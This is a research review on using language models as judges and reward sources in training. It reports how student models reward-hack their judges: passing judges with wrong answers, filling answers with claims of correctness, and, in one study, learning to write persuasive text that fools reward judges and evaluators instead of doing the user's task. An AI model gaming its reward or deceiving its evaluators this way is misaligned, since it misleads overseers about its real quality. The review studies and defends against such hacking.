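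The test could easily have missed a real effect. DeShong and colleagues trained each student only once and had no expert grades. They also describe GPT-6.1 Sol as an imperfect control because its scores were unusual on several measures. A thousand examples may be enough to teach a student Claude's style, in which case adding more would change little. Claude gave higher correctness scores than GPT in all six conditions, which could reflect either favouritism or more lenient scoring overall.

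Both judges also graded correctness and completeness against Claude's original answer. This can reward a student for resembling its generator even if the judge comes from another family. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small students that process news articles, avoids the problem by grading them against the full article rather than the teacher's answer. It also excludes models from the teacher's and the student's families from its panel of judges. When a task has no source document, as with advice to a new manager, a developer who needs a reference could at least take it from a model other than the data generator.

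### Judges that inherit another model's preferences

Judges can inherit preferences too, because many open judges are small models trained to imitate a stronger model's verdicts and explanations. Liu and colleagues call this teacher preference bias. Their Mistral judges, two of which appeared earlier, show how much the bias depends on the source of the training data. The difficult test is again the set of pairs in which one answer is a deliberately bad one written by GPT-4.

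| Mistral judge trained on verdicts from | Accuracy on the difficult test (%) | Accuracy on ordinary MT-Bench pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 | 71.5 |
| No such training | 32.2 | 57.1 |

Training on GPT-4's verdicts made the judge better on ordinary pairs but worse on GPT-4's bad answers, while training on Qwen's verdicts made it better on both. All four judges scored below chance on the difficult test, so most of its difficulty comes from how misleading the bad answers are. The differences between the judges' scores are the evidence that judges inherit traits from the model that supplied their training verdicts.

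The judge seems to learn the bias partly from the explanations. When the researchers kept only examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had reached the same verdict, the judges trained on the two models' explanations still differed by 5 points, down from 8.7. On a second training set, however, the same filter widened the gap from 6.1 to 7.3 points, so it is unclear how much the verdicts contribute. In the explanations the researchers examined, GPT-4 praised qualities typical of its own writing, such as depth and a wealth of information. The trained judge praised these too, and overlooked that an answer was off topic.

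To address this, Liu and colleagues used a second model to filter out doubtful verdicts and rewrite the explanations to focus on serious flaws. Accuracy on the difficult test rose from 18.2% to 39.1% with GPT-3.5 as the second model and to 37.3% with Qwen, but both results were still below chance.

Fine-tuning data can also weaken a judge's preference for text from its own model family. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama models on answers from Llama, from several model families, or from people, and then had them compare summaries of news articles. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter judge's average preference for Llama's summaries was 0.258 higher than for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gap fell to 0.193 after training on Llama's answers, 0.159 after training on answers from several families, and −0.013 after training on human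 answers.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because after training on human answers the small judge chose every source's summaries about half the time, as it would if it could no longer tell good summaries from bad. The 70-billion-parameter judge provides better evidence. With human data, its preference for Llama fell from 0.238 to 0.060, but it still strongly preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones, so it had not started guessing.

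Inherited preferences may be widespread. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another's output. Its controlled tests mostly use models from different American companies, because legal restrictions limit copying between those companies. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that judges on a panel may agree because of shared ancestry rather than independent assessment.

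Even a test for choosing judges can favour the model that generated its data. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 judges on pairs of synthetic conversations. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus wrote them, Opus rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The other judges' ranks barely changed, so a developer can still use such a test by ignoring the generating model's own rank.

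### When the data generator is weaker than the judge

The relative strength of the generator and the judge may matter more than their model families. In early 2024, developers trained many open chatbots to imitate GPT-3.5's answers, then trained them on GPT-4's preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from using a stronger model.

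Several base models were trained as students on the same set of prompts. Some imitated GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of the prompts, then learned from GPT-4's or Claude's preferences on the rest. Their win rates were generally at least 10 percentage points higher than those of students that only imitated GPT-3.5. But students that only imitated GPT-4 or Claude, on all the prompts, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the example responses and supplied the preferences, the preference stage barely improved the students.

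The model that supplied the preferences also graded the finished students, so GPT-4 graded the students that had imitated it. Li and colleagues found far more preference leakage from imitation than from DPO, so the grading probably favoured imitation, and Sharma and colleagues may have underestimated the value of feedback.

The same flaw makes one of their results more informative. The students imitated GPT-4 and then trained on its preferences, a combination missing from the leakage experiments. If DPO had taught them to exploit GPT-4's biases, their win rate should have risen sharply when GPT-4 was the evaluator, but it hardly moved. This suggests that a single round of DPO with a related judge does not greatly amplify the bias. It does not rule out amplification in reinforcement learning, because each training pair contained one GPT-4 answer and one student answer, so the preference stage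 was partly another round of imitation.

Sharma and colleagues also used a simulation to explain why feedback may add so little. The teacher's answers ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The student improved by learning from comparisons between its own answers, but it remained well behind a student that imitated the teacher, because it rarely produced an answer good enough to reinforce. GRPO also trains the student by comparing its own answers, so even an excellent, unrelated judge can only reinforce what the student can already write.

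## Reinforcement learning checked against a hidden answer key

A judge's scores can rise during training because the answers are getting better or because of reward hacking, and on open-ended tasks it is hard to tell which. Several researchers have therefore trained with a judge on problems with known answers, while keeping the answer key out of the reward. The judge sees only the question and the student's answer, and the researchers use the key afterwards to count how many accepted answers were right.

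### A pass rate that rises without the accuracy

Zhou did this with Qwen3 models and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. In each round, the student wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them itself without a reference. It was then trained with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Although this was DPO rather than GRPO, the student can still adapt to the judge, because the judge scores new answers in every round. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using a terse answer format and switching off the models' reasoning mode.

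Training raised the 4-billion-parameter student's pass rate (the share of answers that the judge accepts) from 0.716 to 0.938 on 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

The pass rate mixes correct answers with wrong ones. If a is the student's accuracy, TPR the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and FPR the false-positive rate, then

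pass rate = a · TPR + (1 − a) · FPR

Before training, the judge accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones, which gives

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716

So even at the start, about 72% of the answers that the judge accepted were wrong. Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap between pass rate and accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · (1 − TPR)

With accuracy flat and TPR already near 1, the gap can grow only if FPR rises. Zhou used the untrained model as a fixed judge on 128 of the problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers the student gave before training and 89% of those it gave afterwards, so the rise did not come from the judge becoming more lenient. The newly accepted answers were also shorter on average, so padding doesn't explain it either. In a control run that rewarded matches with the answer key instead of the judge's approval, the gap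 hardly moved and accuracy rose by 3 points.

Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, the share of questions the student gets wrong. The gap must therefore be small when the student gets most questions right. When Zhou let the students reason before answering, their accuracy started between 0.76 and 0.88, and the gap after training was about 0.09 to 0.13. Judge rewards are most dangerous on tasks the student does badly, which are often the tasks where a developer most wants it to improve.

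Accuracy can also rise first and collapse later. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a Qwen base model on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO. The reward was based on the probability that the model itself would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy climbed from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as when the reward came from the answer key. Training probably taught the model to use an ability it already had, since Qwen models of this size solve most such problems when they reason. But when training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the answers filled up with claims that they were correct.

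### The same answers scored by other families

The student in Zhou's experiment was its own judge. To test whether a judge from another family would catch the errors, Zhou had other judges score the same answers without any further training. The table gives the results for the run with the mildest effect of the three.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training (%) | Correct answers accepted, before → after (%) |
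|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the student's own judge) | 65.1 → 90.6 | 96.4 → 96.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 → 83.3 | 94.5 → 93.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 94.6 → 93.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 75.0 → 65.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Qwen 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8 → 55.2 | 74.9 → 63.8 |

The Gemma judge had no part in the training, yet it ended up accepting slightly more wrong answers than the student's own judge. A larger judge from the student's family would have been the better choice. The Llama judge accepted the fewest wrong answers, but by the end it also rejected a third of the correct ones. It became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with the gap between its acceptance rates for the two shrinking from 27 percentage points to 8.

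Zhou also trained the Qwen student with the Llama judge supplying the verdicts. The final gap was 0.40, compared with 0.61 with the student's own judge on the same 128 test problems. The Llama judge accepted fewer wrong answers from the start, so the improvement may not be due to the judge's model family.

The result also occurs with students other than Qwen, but less consistently. With Gemma as both student and judge, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs. In the other two the pass rate didn't rise, so a developer who tried this set-up only once could easily conclude that it was safe. When a Qwen judge rescored the answers from two of the three affected runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted had risen from 35% to 62% in one run and 64% in the other.

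The wording of a judge's prompt can matter more than the judge's model family. In a test on programming problems, Zhou had each judge choose among 16 programs per problem, then compared the share of chosen programs that the judge passed with the share that passed hidden tests. The Llama judge's pass rate was 11 points too low under a strict instruction and 72 points too high under a lenient one. This 83-point gap was larger than the gap between any two judges under the strict instruction.

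### Panels as rewards

A panel that required Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree still accepted 55% of wrong answers after training in the run shown above, and an average of 65% over three runs. If the three judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted about 47% of wrong answers in that run (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to the same thing, how plausible an answer looks. Write s for an answer's plausibility and qᵢ(s) for the probability that judge i accepts a wrong answer of that plausibility. If every qᵢ rises with s, and the judges are otherwise independent, then

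E[q₁(s) · q₂(s) · q₃(s)] ≥ E[q₁(s)] · E[q₂(s)] · E[q₃(s)]

The left side is the panel's false-positive rate, averaged over wrong answers, and the right side is the rate independent judges would have. Suppose half the student's wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Training then raises the plausible share to 90% without changing the judges.

| Wrong answers accepted by | Half look plausible | 90% look plausible |
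|---|---|---|
| One judge | 50% | 74% |
| At least two of three | 50% | 82% |
| All three | 26% | 46% |

Every voting rule gets worse, and majority voting ends up worse than a single judge. The argument applies to any rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection, including averaging and majority voting. Kohli's panel of nine showed that extra judges of the same kind add little. A panel avoids the problem only if at least one member judges by something other than plausibility.

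In Zhou's runs, training directly on the unanimous verdict of the three-judge panel raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, with accuracy unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that took no part in the reward went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the scores of four models from different developers, one of them the student itself. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had with one judge. Showing the judge the true answer on 1% of the training prompts largely prevented the collapse. For tasks with at least a few trustworthy answers, that may be cheaper than running three extra judges.

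### Making the judge answer first

Zhou made the same judge much harder to fool by having it solve the problem before comparing answers. The judge still sees the student's answer, but it must write "My answer:" followed by its own solution, and it accepts only if the two match. On 128 problems, this reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted. An ordinary instruction to solve the problem independently and reject when uncertain had left the rate at 71.9%.

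The size of that difference shows how strongly the student's answer had influenced the judge. A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge solves 93% of these problems by itself, so its false-positive rate would be at most 7% if it compared each student's answer with one it had worked out independently. A rate of 71.9% is possible only if the judge takes its answer from the student's. The method also worked for a Llama judge, whose false-positive rate fell to 3.5%.

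In the strictest version, the judge solves the problem without seeing the student's answer, and a program compares the two answers. Zhou used this version as the training reward in three runs, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The student's accuracy stayed flat, so the reward prevented the damage but did not improve the student. In the repeat with a Gemma student, the blind judge could reason for up to 2,048 tokens and the ordinary judge for only 256, so some of the blind judge's advantage may come from the longer reasoning.

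Answering first helps only a judge that can do the task. On the programming problems, it cut the overestimate from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong. In an example from *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the judge's own program failed one of three hidden checks, for a score of 0.667, and in one of two runs the candidate programs settled at exactly the same score.

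In the main experiment, the judge and the student were the same Qwen model. The judge was far more accurate than the student because it worked the problems out, so the experiment did not need an unrelated judge. An unrelated judge could still help in this setting, because a judge that shares the student's mistakes will arrive at the same wrong answers.

### Judge accuracy and judge family

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) compared judges more systematically. Wang first trained two Qwen2.5 students, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to imitate 2,000 of GSM8K's human-written solutions. Wang then used GRPO to train them for 150 to 250 steps against one of eight judges, in 12 combinations and 42 runs. The judges answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, and the reward was the rescaled probability of "Yes".

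Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept from the start, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error the student used up:

fooled fraction = (FPR − starting FPR) / (1 − starting FPR)

The table covers the smaller student. An answer counts as accepted if the judge scores it above a threshold that 80% of correct answers cleared before training. Judge accuracy, also measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

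| Judge | Judge accuracy | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training (%) | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16 → 47 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27 → 86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28 → 76 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27 → 89 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45 → 91 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 43 → 99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45 → 99 | 0.98 |

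Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge, from the student's own family, had the lowest fooled fraction, at 0.37, compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Following the usual advice to avoid a judge from the student's family would have given a worse reward here. But the 7B Qwen judge was also the most accurate of the seven judges, and accuracy predicts most of the ordering. Across all 12 combinations, more accurate judges tended to have lower fooled fractions (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

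It is fairer to compare judges of equal accuracy. The 3B Qwen and 8B Llama judges had nearly the same starting accuracy, 0.844 and 0.842, but the student fooled the Qwen judge more. The 3B Llama judge also did better than the small Qwen and OLMo judges of similar accuracy. This seems to be a strength of Llama judges on this task rather than a benefit of coming from a different family than the student, because the OLMo judges also come from a different family and did no better than the Qwen judges. With two to four runs per combination, the difference could also be partly luck.

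The judge's quality mattered, rather than how far it outclassed the student. The 3B judge is 6.3 times the size of the smaller student, and the 7B judge is 4.9 times the size of the larger one, yet the smaller student reached a fooled fraction of one half 3.5 times sooner. Wang cautions that 12 combinations can't formally separate the two explanations. A more accurate judge also isn't always harder to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), where judges see a reference answer, the student exploited a specially trained judge in all three runs on hard problems but exploited that judge's less accurate base model in only one.

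The wrong answers that fooled the judge contained ordinary mistakes. In one example, the student correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and gets a high score from the 7B Qwen judge. Most of the answers Wang read that fooled the judge set up the problem wrongly, and arithmetic slips were the next most common error. The answers were fluent and confident, and in most combinations they were shorter than the wrong answers that the judge rejected.

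Students also adapted to their judge's style. In all eight runs with the 3B Qwen judge, the student kept the answer format it had learned from the GSM8K solutions. With the 3B Llama judge, several students switched to "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own writing.

None of the 12 combinations raised accuracy on new problems by more than about 4 points at any stage. Accuracy ended where it began with the 7B Qwen judge, and the smaller student's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% with the 1B OLMo judge. The training recipe explains part of this. When Wang replaced the judge with the answer key, the larger student gained 5.4 points but the smaller one had no clear gain, so flat accuracy in the smaller student isn't evidence against a judge.

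A judge from another family may be more useful as a monitor than as the reward. Wang took wrong answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama judge, whose fooled fraction was only 0.07 to 0.36. The same formula applied to Zhou's figures gives 0.17 for the Llama judge and 0.65 for Gemma. How much an outside monitor catches therefore depends heavily on which judge is used, and a developer can measure this by testing the judge on labelled answers.

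### Errors that stay with one question and errors that spread

Yue and Vance studied both wrong answers that the judge accepts and correct answers that it rejects, and asked which of these errors affect the student's answers to questions it never trained on. Their students, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, answered short factual questions. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so a student gains by answering only if it is right more than half the time. They trained the students with GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions.

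In one test, the grader followed the answer key but also rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers that no student could predict. These were always the same answers. After training, 83–85% of the students' remaining wrong answers to the training questions earned the reward. On new questions the share was 35–36%, about what chance would give. The students had memorised the rewarded answers one by one and learned no general pattern from them.

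Other errors do spread to new questions. Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions, so 0 means the error had no effect on new questions and 1 means its effect was as large there as on the training questions.

| Error in the grader | Carry-over to new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewards arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rewards wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
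| Rejects correct answers, as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
| Rewards wrong answers that every judge accepts | 0.26 |
| Rewards long answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects correct answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A judge's error spreads to new questions if the student can recognise when it applies. Length is visible in any answer and topic in any question, but nothing in a new question shows which wrong answer a judge would happen to like. By this logic, a judge's preference for a writing style should spread well, because every answer has a style. Errors shared by judges from different families also spread more than errors peculiar to one judge, which again limits how much switching to a judge from another family can help.

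By contrast, a grader's knowledge hardly carries over to new questions, because the model answers them without the grader. Training with the answer key, or with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, corrected only about one more answer per hundred new questions than training with no outside knowledge.

### Twelve verdicts

The training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. The Llama student answered 12 correctly, but a Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 correct answers. After training, the student said "I don't know" when asked about 98% of the 187 other former-state capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had declined, so it had not forgotten them.

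The judge's strictness was a large part of the cause. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it accepted 70–80% of all answers, and its students never learned to admit ignorance. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers, which meant rejecting any answer with less than about a 0.98 probability of being correct, by the judge's estimate. This threshold would reject Rome as the capital of the Roman Republic, which the judge had given a probability of 0.96.

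Yue and Vance tested whether those few verdicts caused the loss by copying a Mistral judge's rejections into a fixed answer key and changing only the verdicts on the twelve.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals declined by the Llama student (%) | By the Qwen student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 |
| 8 | 91 | 81 |
| 12 | 97 | 76 |

Four verdicts among 750 questions led the Llama student to decline most questions in a category. The pattern was the same with a less strict grader, which accepted as many answers as the true key would. The student declined 5% of the category's questions when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected all twelve. Even with all twelve rejected, the student said "I don't know" to only 6% of new questions overall, so someone watching its accuracy and its overall rate of declining would have noticed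 nothing odd.

Judge family is a poor guide here too. Under the strict threshold, the Qwen student declined 82% of the capitals it knew with the Qwen judge, 64% with Mistral, 56% with Gemma and 53% with OLMo. With the same judges, in the same order, the Llama student declined 98%, 94%, 91% and 89% under the strict threshold, and 42%, 38%, 3% and 7% under the more lenient one. Avoiding the Qwen judge would have been right for both students, so the Qwen student's results don't show a penalty for using a related judge.

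The five-judge majority vote mentioned earlier, which added a judge from IBM's Granite family, told right answers from wrong ones better than its members did. But at the same strictness it rejected 11 of the 12 answers from the Qwen student and 10 of the 12 from the Llama student, and the students then declined to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known, respectively. Better average accuracy helps little if the remaining errors all fall on one kind of question. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two of the Qwen student's answers and four of the Llama student's, but the researchers did not train with it.

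Yue and Vance recommend a check before training that needs no answer key. The developer samples the untrained student many times, keeps the answers it gives consistently, and counts how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. Under strict judges, these counts ranked the kinds of question reasonably well by how often the Llama student later declined them (a rank correlation of 0.65). The ranking was poor at the more lenient threshold (0.14), where the student declined too few questions for a meaningful comparison.

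### The student's own vote as the reward

If so little of the grader's knowledge helps on new questions, the student might do just as well grading itself. Yue and Vance sampled the untrained student 32 times on each training question. If at least 20 answers agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The method took 24,000 short samples in total, while a judge has to score up to 30,720 answers in every run.

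Students trained this way scored 0.2 points lower than those trained with the real answer key, on a scale where a perfect student earns 100 (averaged over two students and three sets of questions; 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). They declined to answer for only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. Better graders still help a little: students scored 2.0 points higher with Claude Sonnet as the judge than with the vote, and 3.1 points higher than with the vote when the judge saw the reference answer.

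The vote fails when the student is confidently wrong. On one set of trivia questions, the Qwen student's answers with 20 to 25 agreeing samples were right only 47% of the time. Rewarding those answers taught it to answer nearly everything, and it ended 3.4 points below the student trained with the key. Requiring 27 agreeing samples solved this, but the method then needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold.

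Yue and Vance also took the vote before training and kept it fixed, which matters because a student that votes again at every step can earn the reward by making its answers agree, whether or not they are right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen student trained this way on science questions ended up giving "0" as its final answer to unrelated problems, sometimes right after working out the correct result. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes the usual course as early improvement followed by collapse, and cites experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. The larger the set, the more a student gains from a habit that makes all its answers agree at once. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is still unsettled when such rewards can safely replace a real check.

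### From short answers to advice

All these students were small, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks had a short answer that a program could check. The two most successful remedies depend on having short answers to compare. A judge can write down "6 hours" and compare it with the student's result, and a program can count how many of 32 samples give "Belgrade". Neither remedy works on the new manager's question about missed deadlines, which has no single right answer. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric before it reads the answer, but has not tested this.

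The former-state result may not carry over to open-ended requests either. Yue and Vance looked for the same pattern in 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests that a student could answer or refuse. Two judges scored the answers, and their rejections of harmless ones did not cluster in any category. This left no pattern for a student to learn, so Yue and Vance did not train a model on the task.

These experiments also don't examine the relation between the judge and the data generator. Wang's student models imitated solutions written by people, and the others started from released models without first imitating a known generator. The runs therefore compare the judge's model family only with the student's.

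## Reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks: judge size, reasoning and scoring format

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to tell whether a student's rising scores mean better answers. Most have a stronger judge grade the same answers, and a few have people do it. But in one controlled study, the student that looked best had learned to fool both the judge that supplied its rewards and the stronger judge that checked its answers.

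### A strong model as the standard

In that study, Liu and colleagues, whose 0-to-9 scores were the example at the start, treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b as correct by definition. This open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI scored about 164,000 answers to general instructions. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores and then supplied the rewards. The researchers thought a Qwen3 model would also have been a reasonable standard, but avoided using one to prevent bias, since the reward judges were Qwen3 models too.

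Some of the judges gave a score straight away. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, reasoned in writing first. They learned to do this by imitating the standard's own reasoning, and then by a round of GRPO with the reward

1 − (predicted score − standard's score)² / 81

where 81 is the largest possible squared error on a scale from 0 to 9. The GRPO round mainly reduced malformed output, from 5–10% of cases to under 1%.

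The students, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, trained for up to 1,200 steps, and the standard scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts during training. No people rated the answers, though the researchers read some of them. This design shows when a reward judge and the standard diverge, but it can't reveal a mistake that both make.

### Larger judges

All the non-reasoning judges, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, led to reward hacking. Most students eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the standard rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Using the largest judge and the Llama student, Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but none prevented the hacking. A developer could still benefit from a larger judge by stopping training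 at the peak. But finding the peak requires some other measurement, because the reward keeps rising after it.

A larger judge helped more clearly when Whitehouse and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student on 3,000 maths problems. The judges reasoned before scoring and saw no reference answers. The test questions came from five maths competitions and had numerical answers, so the test scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

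| Judge that supplied the rewards | Student's average maths score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained on the student's answers | 43.4 |

The 120-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 32-billion-parameter one. Training the 32B judge to recognise the student's correct answers raised its accuracy from 70% to 81%, but the student's score by only 1.5 points. The same training left a 1.7B judge's accuracy at 57%, and its student did slightly worse than one trained with the original 1.7B model as judge.

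### Reasoning judges and deceptive answers

The students that Liu and colleagues trained with 4B and 8B reasoning judges seemed to avoid reward hacking, because the standard's scores for them rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly to a very high level. But when the researchers read 100 answers by the Llama student of the 4B judge, they found that it had learned to write text that persuades a judge to give it a high score instead of doing what the user asked. The judge's instructions already contained a rule against such answers, and rewriting them to target this behaviour did not help gpt-oss-120b catch it.

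The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing prompts of the newer version of ArenaHard, GPT-4.1 preferred the small Llama student's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1's own answers won 79% of the time, and those of OpenAI's o3 won 92%. On the benchmark's harder prompts, where the opponent was o3-mini, the student won only 39% of the time. The two Qwen students did worse on ArenaHard than the Llama student.

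The student, the reward judge and the evaluators in this experiment came from three different model families, and none of the judges detected the deception. But the judges were not fully independent, because the Qwen judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. ArenaHard can also use Gemini 2.5 as its judge, but Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 because its versions are easier to track. We therefore don't know whether a judge with no connection to OpenAI would have detected the deception.

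ArenaHard also missed reward hacking in another study. In one of the planted-bias runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward included a bonus for self-praise. The student's score on a test of instruction-following fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, whereas training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. Yet the student trained with the bonus scored higher on ArenaHard, with 10.5 against 8.5 for the one trained without it. The researchers suspect that the evaluating judge gave higher scores to the same habits that the reward had encouraged.

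When hacking appeared in those runs, it began anywhere between step 68 and step 478, so a short run without visible hacking is weak evidence that a judge is safe. Hacking tended to start later when the feature that earned the bonus was less common in good answers than in bad ones, presumably because improving its answers did not then lead the student to use that feature more.

### What the successful judges had in common

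Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what produced the high scores. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the standard on 738 test answers, before the judge was used for training. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. "High" in the last column means only that the standard gave the students high scores, which the Llama student got by deception.

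| Qwen3 judge | Agreement | Students' scores from the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the next two on average |
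| 4B, copied reasoning, full length | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, copied reasoning, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | High |

Reasoning alone didn't prevent reward hacking. Judges that skipped the imitation stage and learned to reason only through GRPO led to the same hacking as judges that didn't reason. When an untrained Qwen3 4B reasoned before scoring, its students' rewards rose quickly, but the students improved little by the standard. Very small judges didn't benefit much from reasoning either. At 1.7 billion parameters, a reasoning judge led to milder hacking and a higher peak than a non-reasoning one, but its students still got worse as training continued.

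gpt-oss-120b wrote a separate list of rubrics for each prompt. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but raised the trained judge's by only two points. Models trained on the trained judge's rewards still learned to exploit it when it used rubrics.

### Why agreement on a test set did not predict the result

The 4B judge with copied reasoning and the 8B judge trained only with GRPO agreed with the standard almost equally well, at 85.9 and 86.0, but led to opposite results. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table but still failed.

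One explanation is that the test set contains ordinary answers by other models. If a judge badly overrates one unusual kind of answer that makes up a thousandth of the test set, its agreement hardly changes. But a student that discovers this kind of answer can produce it every time. Experiments by Whitehouse and colleagues support this explanation. They trained two 32B judges on answers by other models (a Llama and a larger Qwen), and both judges became more accurate on answers like those. But the students trained with these judges scored 41.1 and 40.4 in maths, slightly below the 41.9 reached with the untrained judge. Liu and colleagues' judges had also learned only from other models' answers.

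Agreement is also easier to achieve across a varied test set than within one group of answers. For two sets of scores, Krippendorff's alpha is approximately

α = 1 − (average squared difference between the two scores) / (2 × variance of all the scores)

If the scores on the test set have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, an agreement of 88 leaves a typical difference of about 1.2 points between the judge and the standard. That is small compared with the range from a terrible answer to an excellent one. But GRPO depends entirely on the differences between one student's eight answers to the same question, and those may be smaller than 1.2 points.

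The most worrying possibility is that the successful judges shared the standard's weaknesses. If a judge copies the standard's reasoning, an answer that fools the judge may fool the standard too. A judge that has only learned to predict the standard's scores has weaknesses of its own, and the standard catches students that exploit them. If so, the table mostly shows whether the students exploited weaknesses that the standard shares. For a developer, hacking that a stronger judge catches is less dangerous because the evaluation reveals it.

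### Gains from rubrics and reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics clearly help in medicine. In one comparison, they trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to score answers | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own impression, from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
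| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

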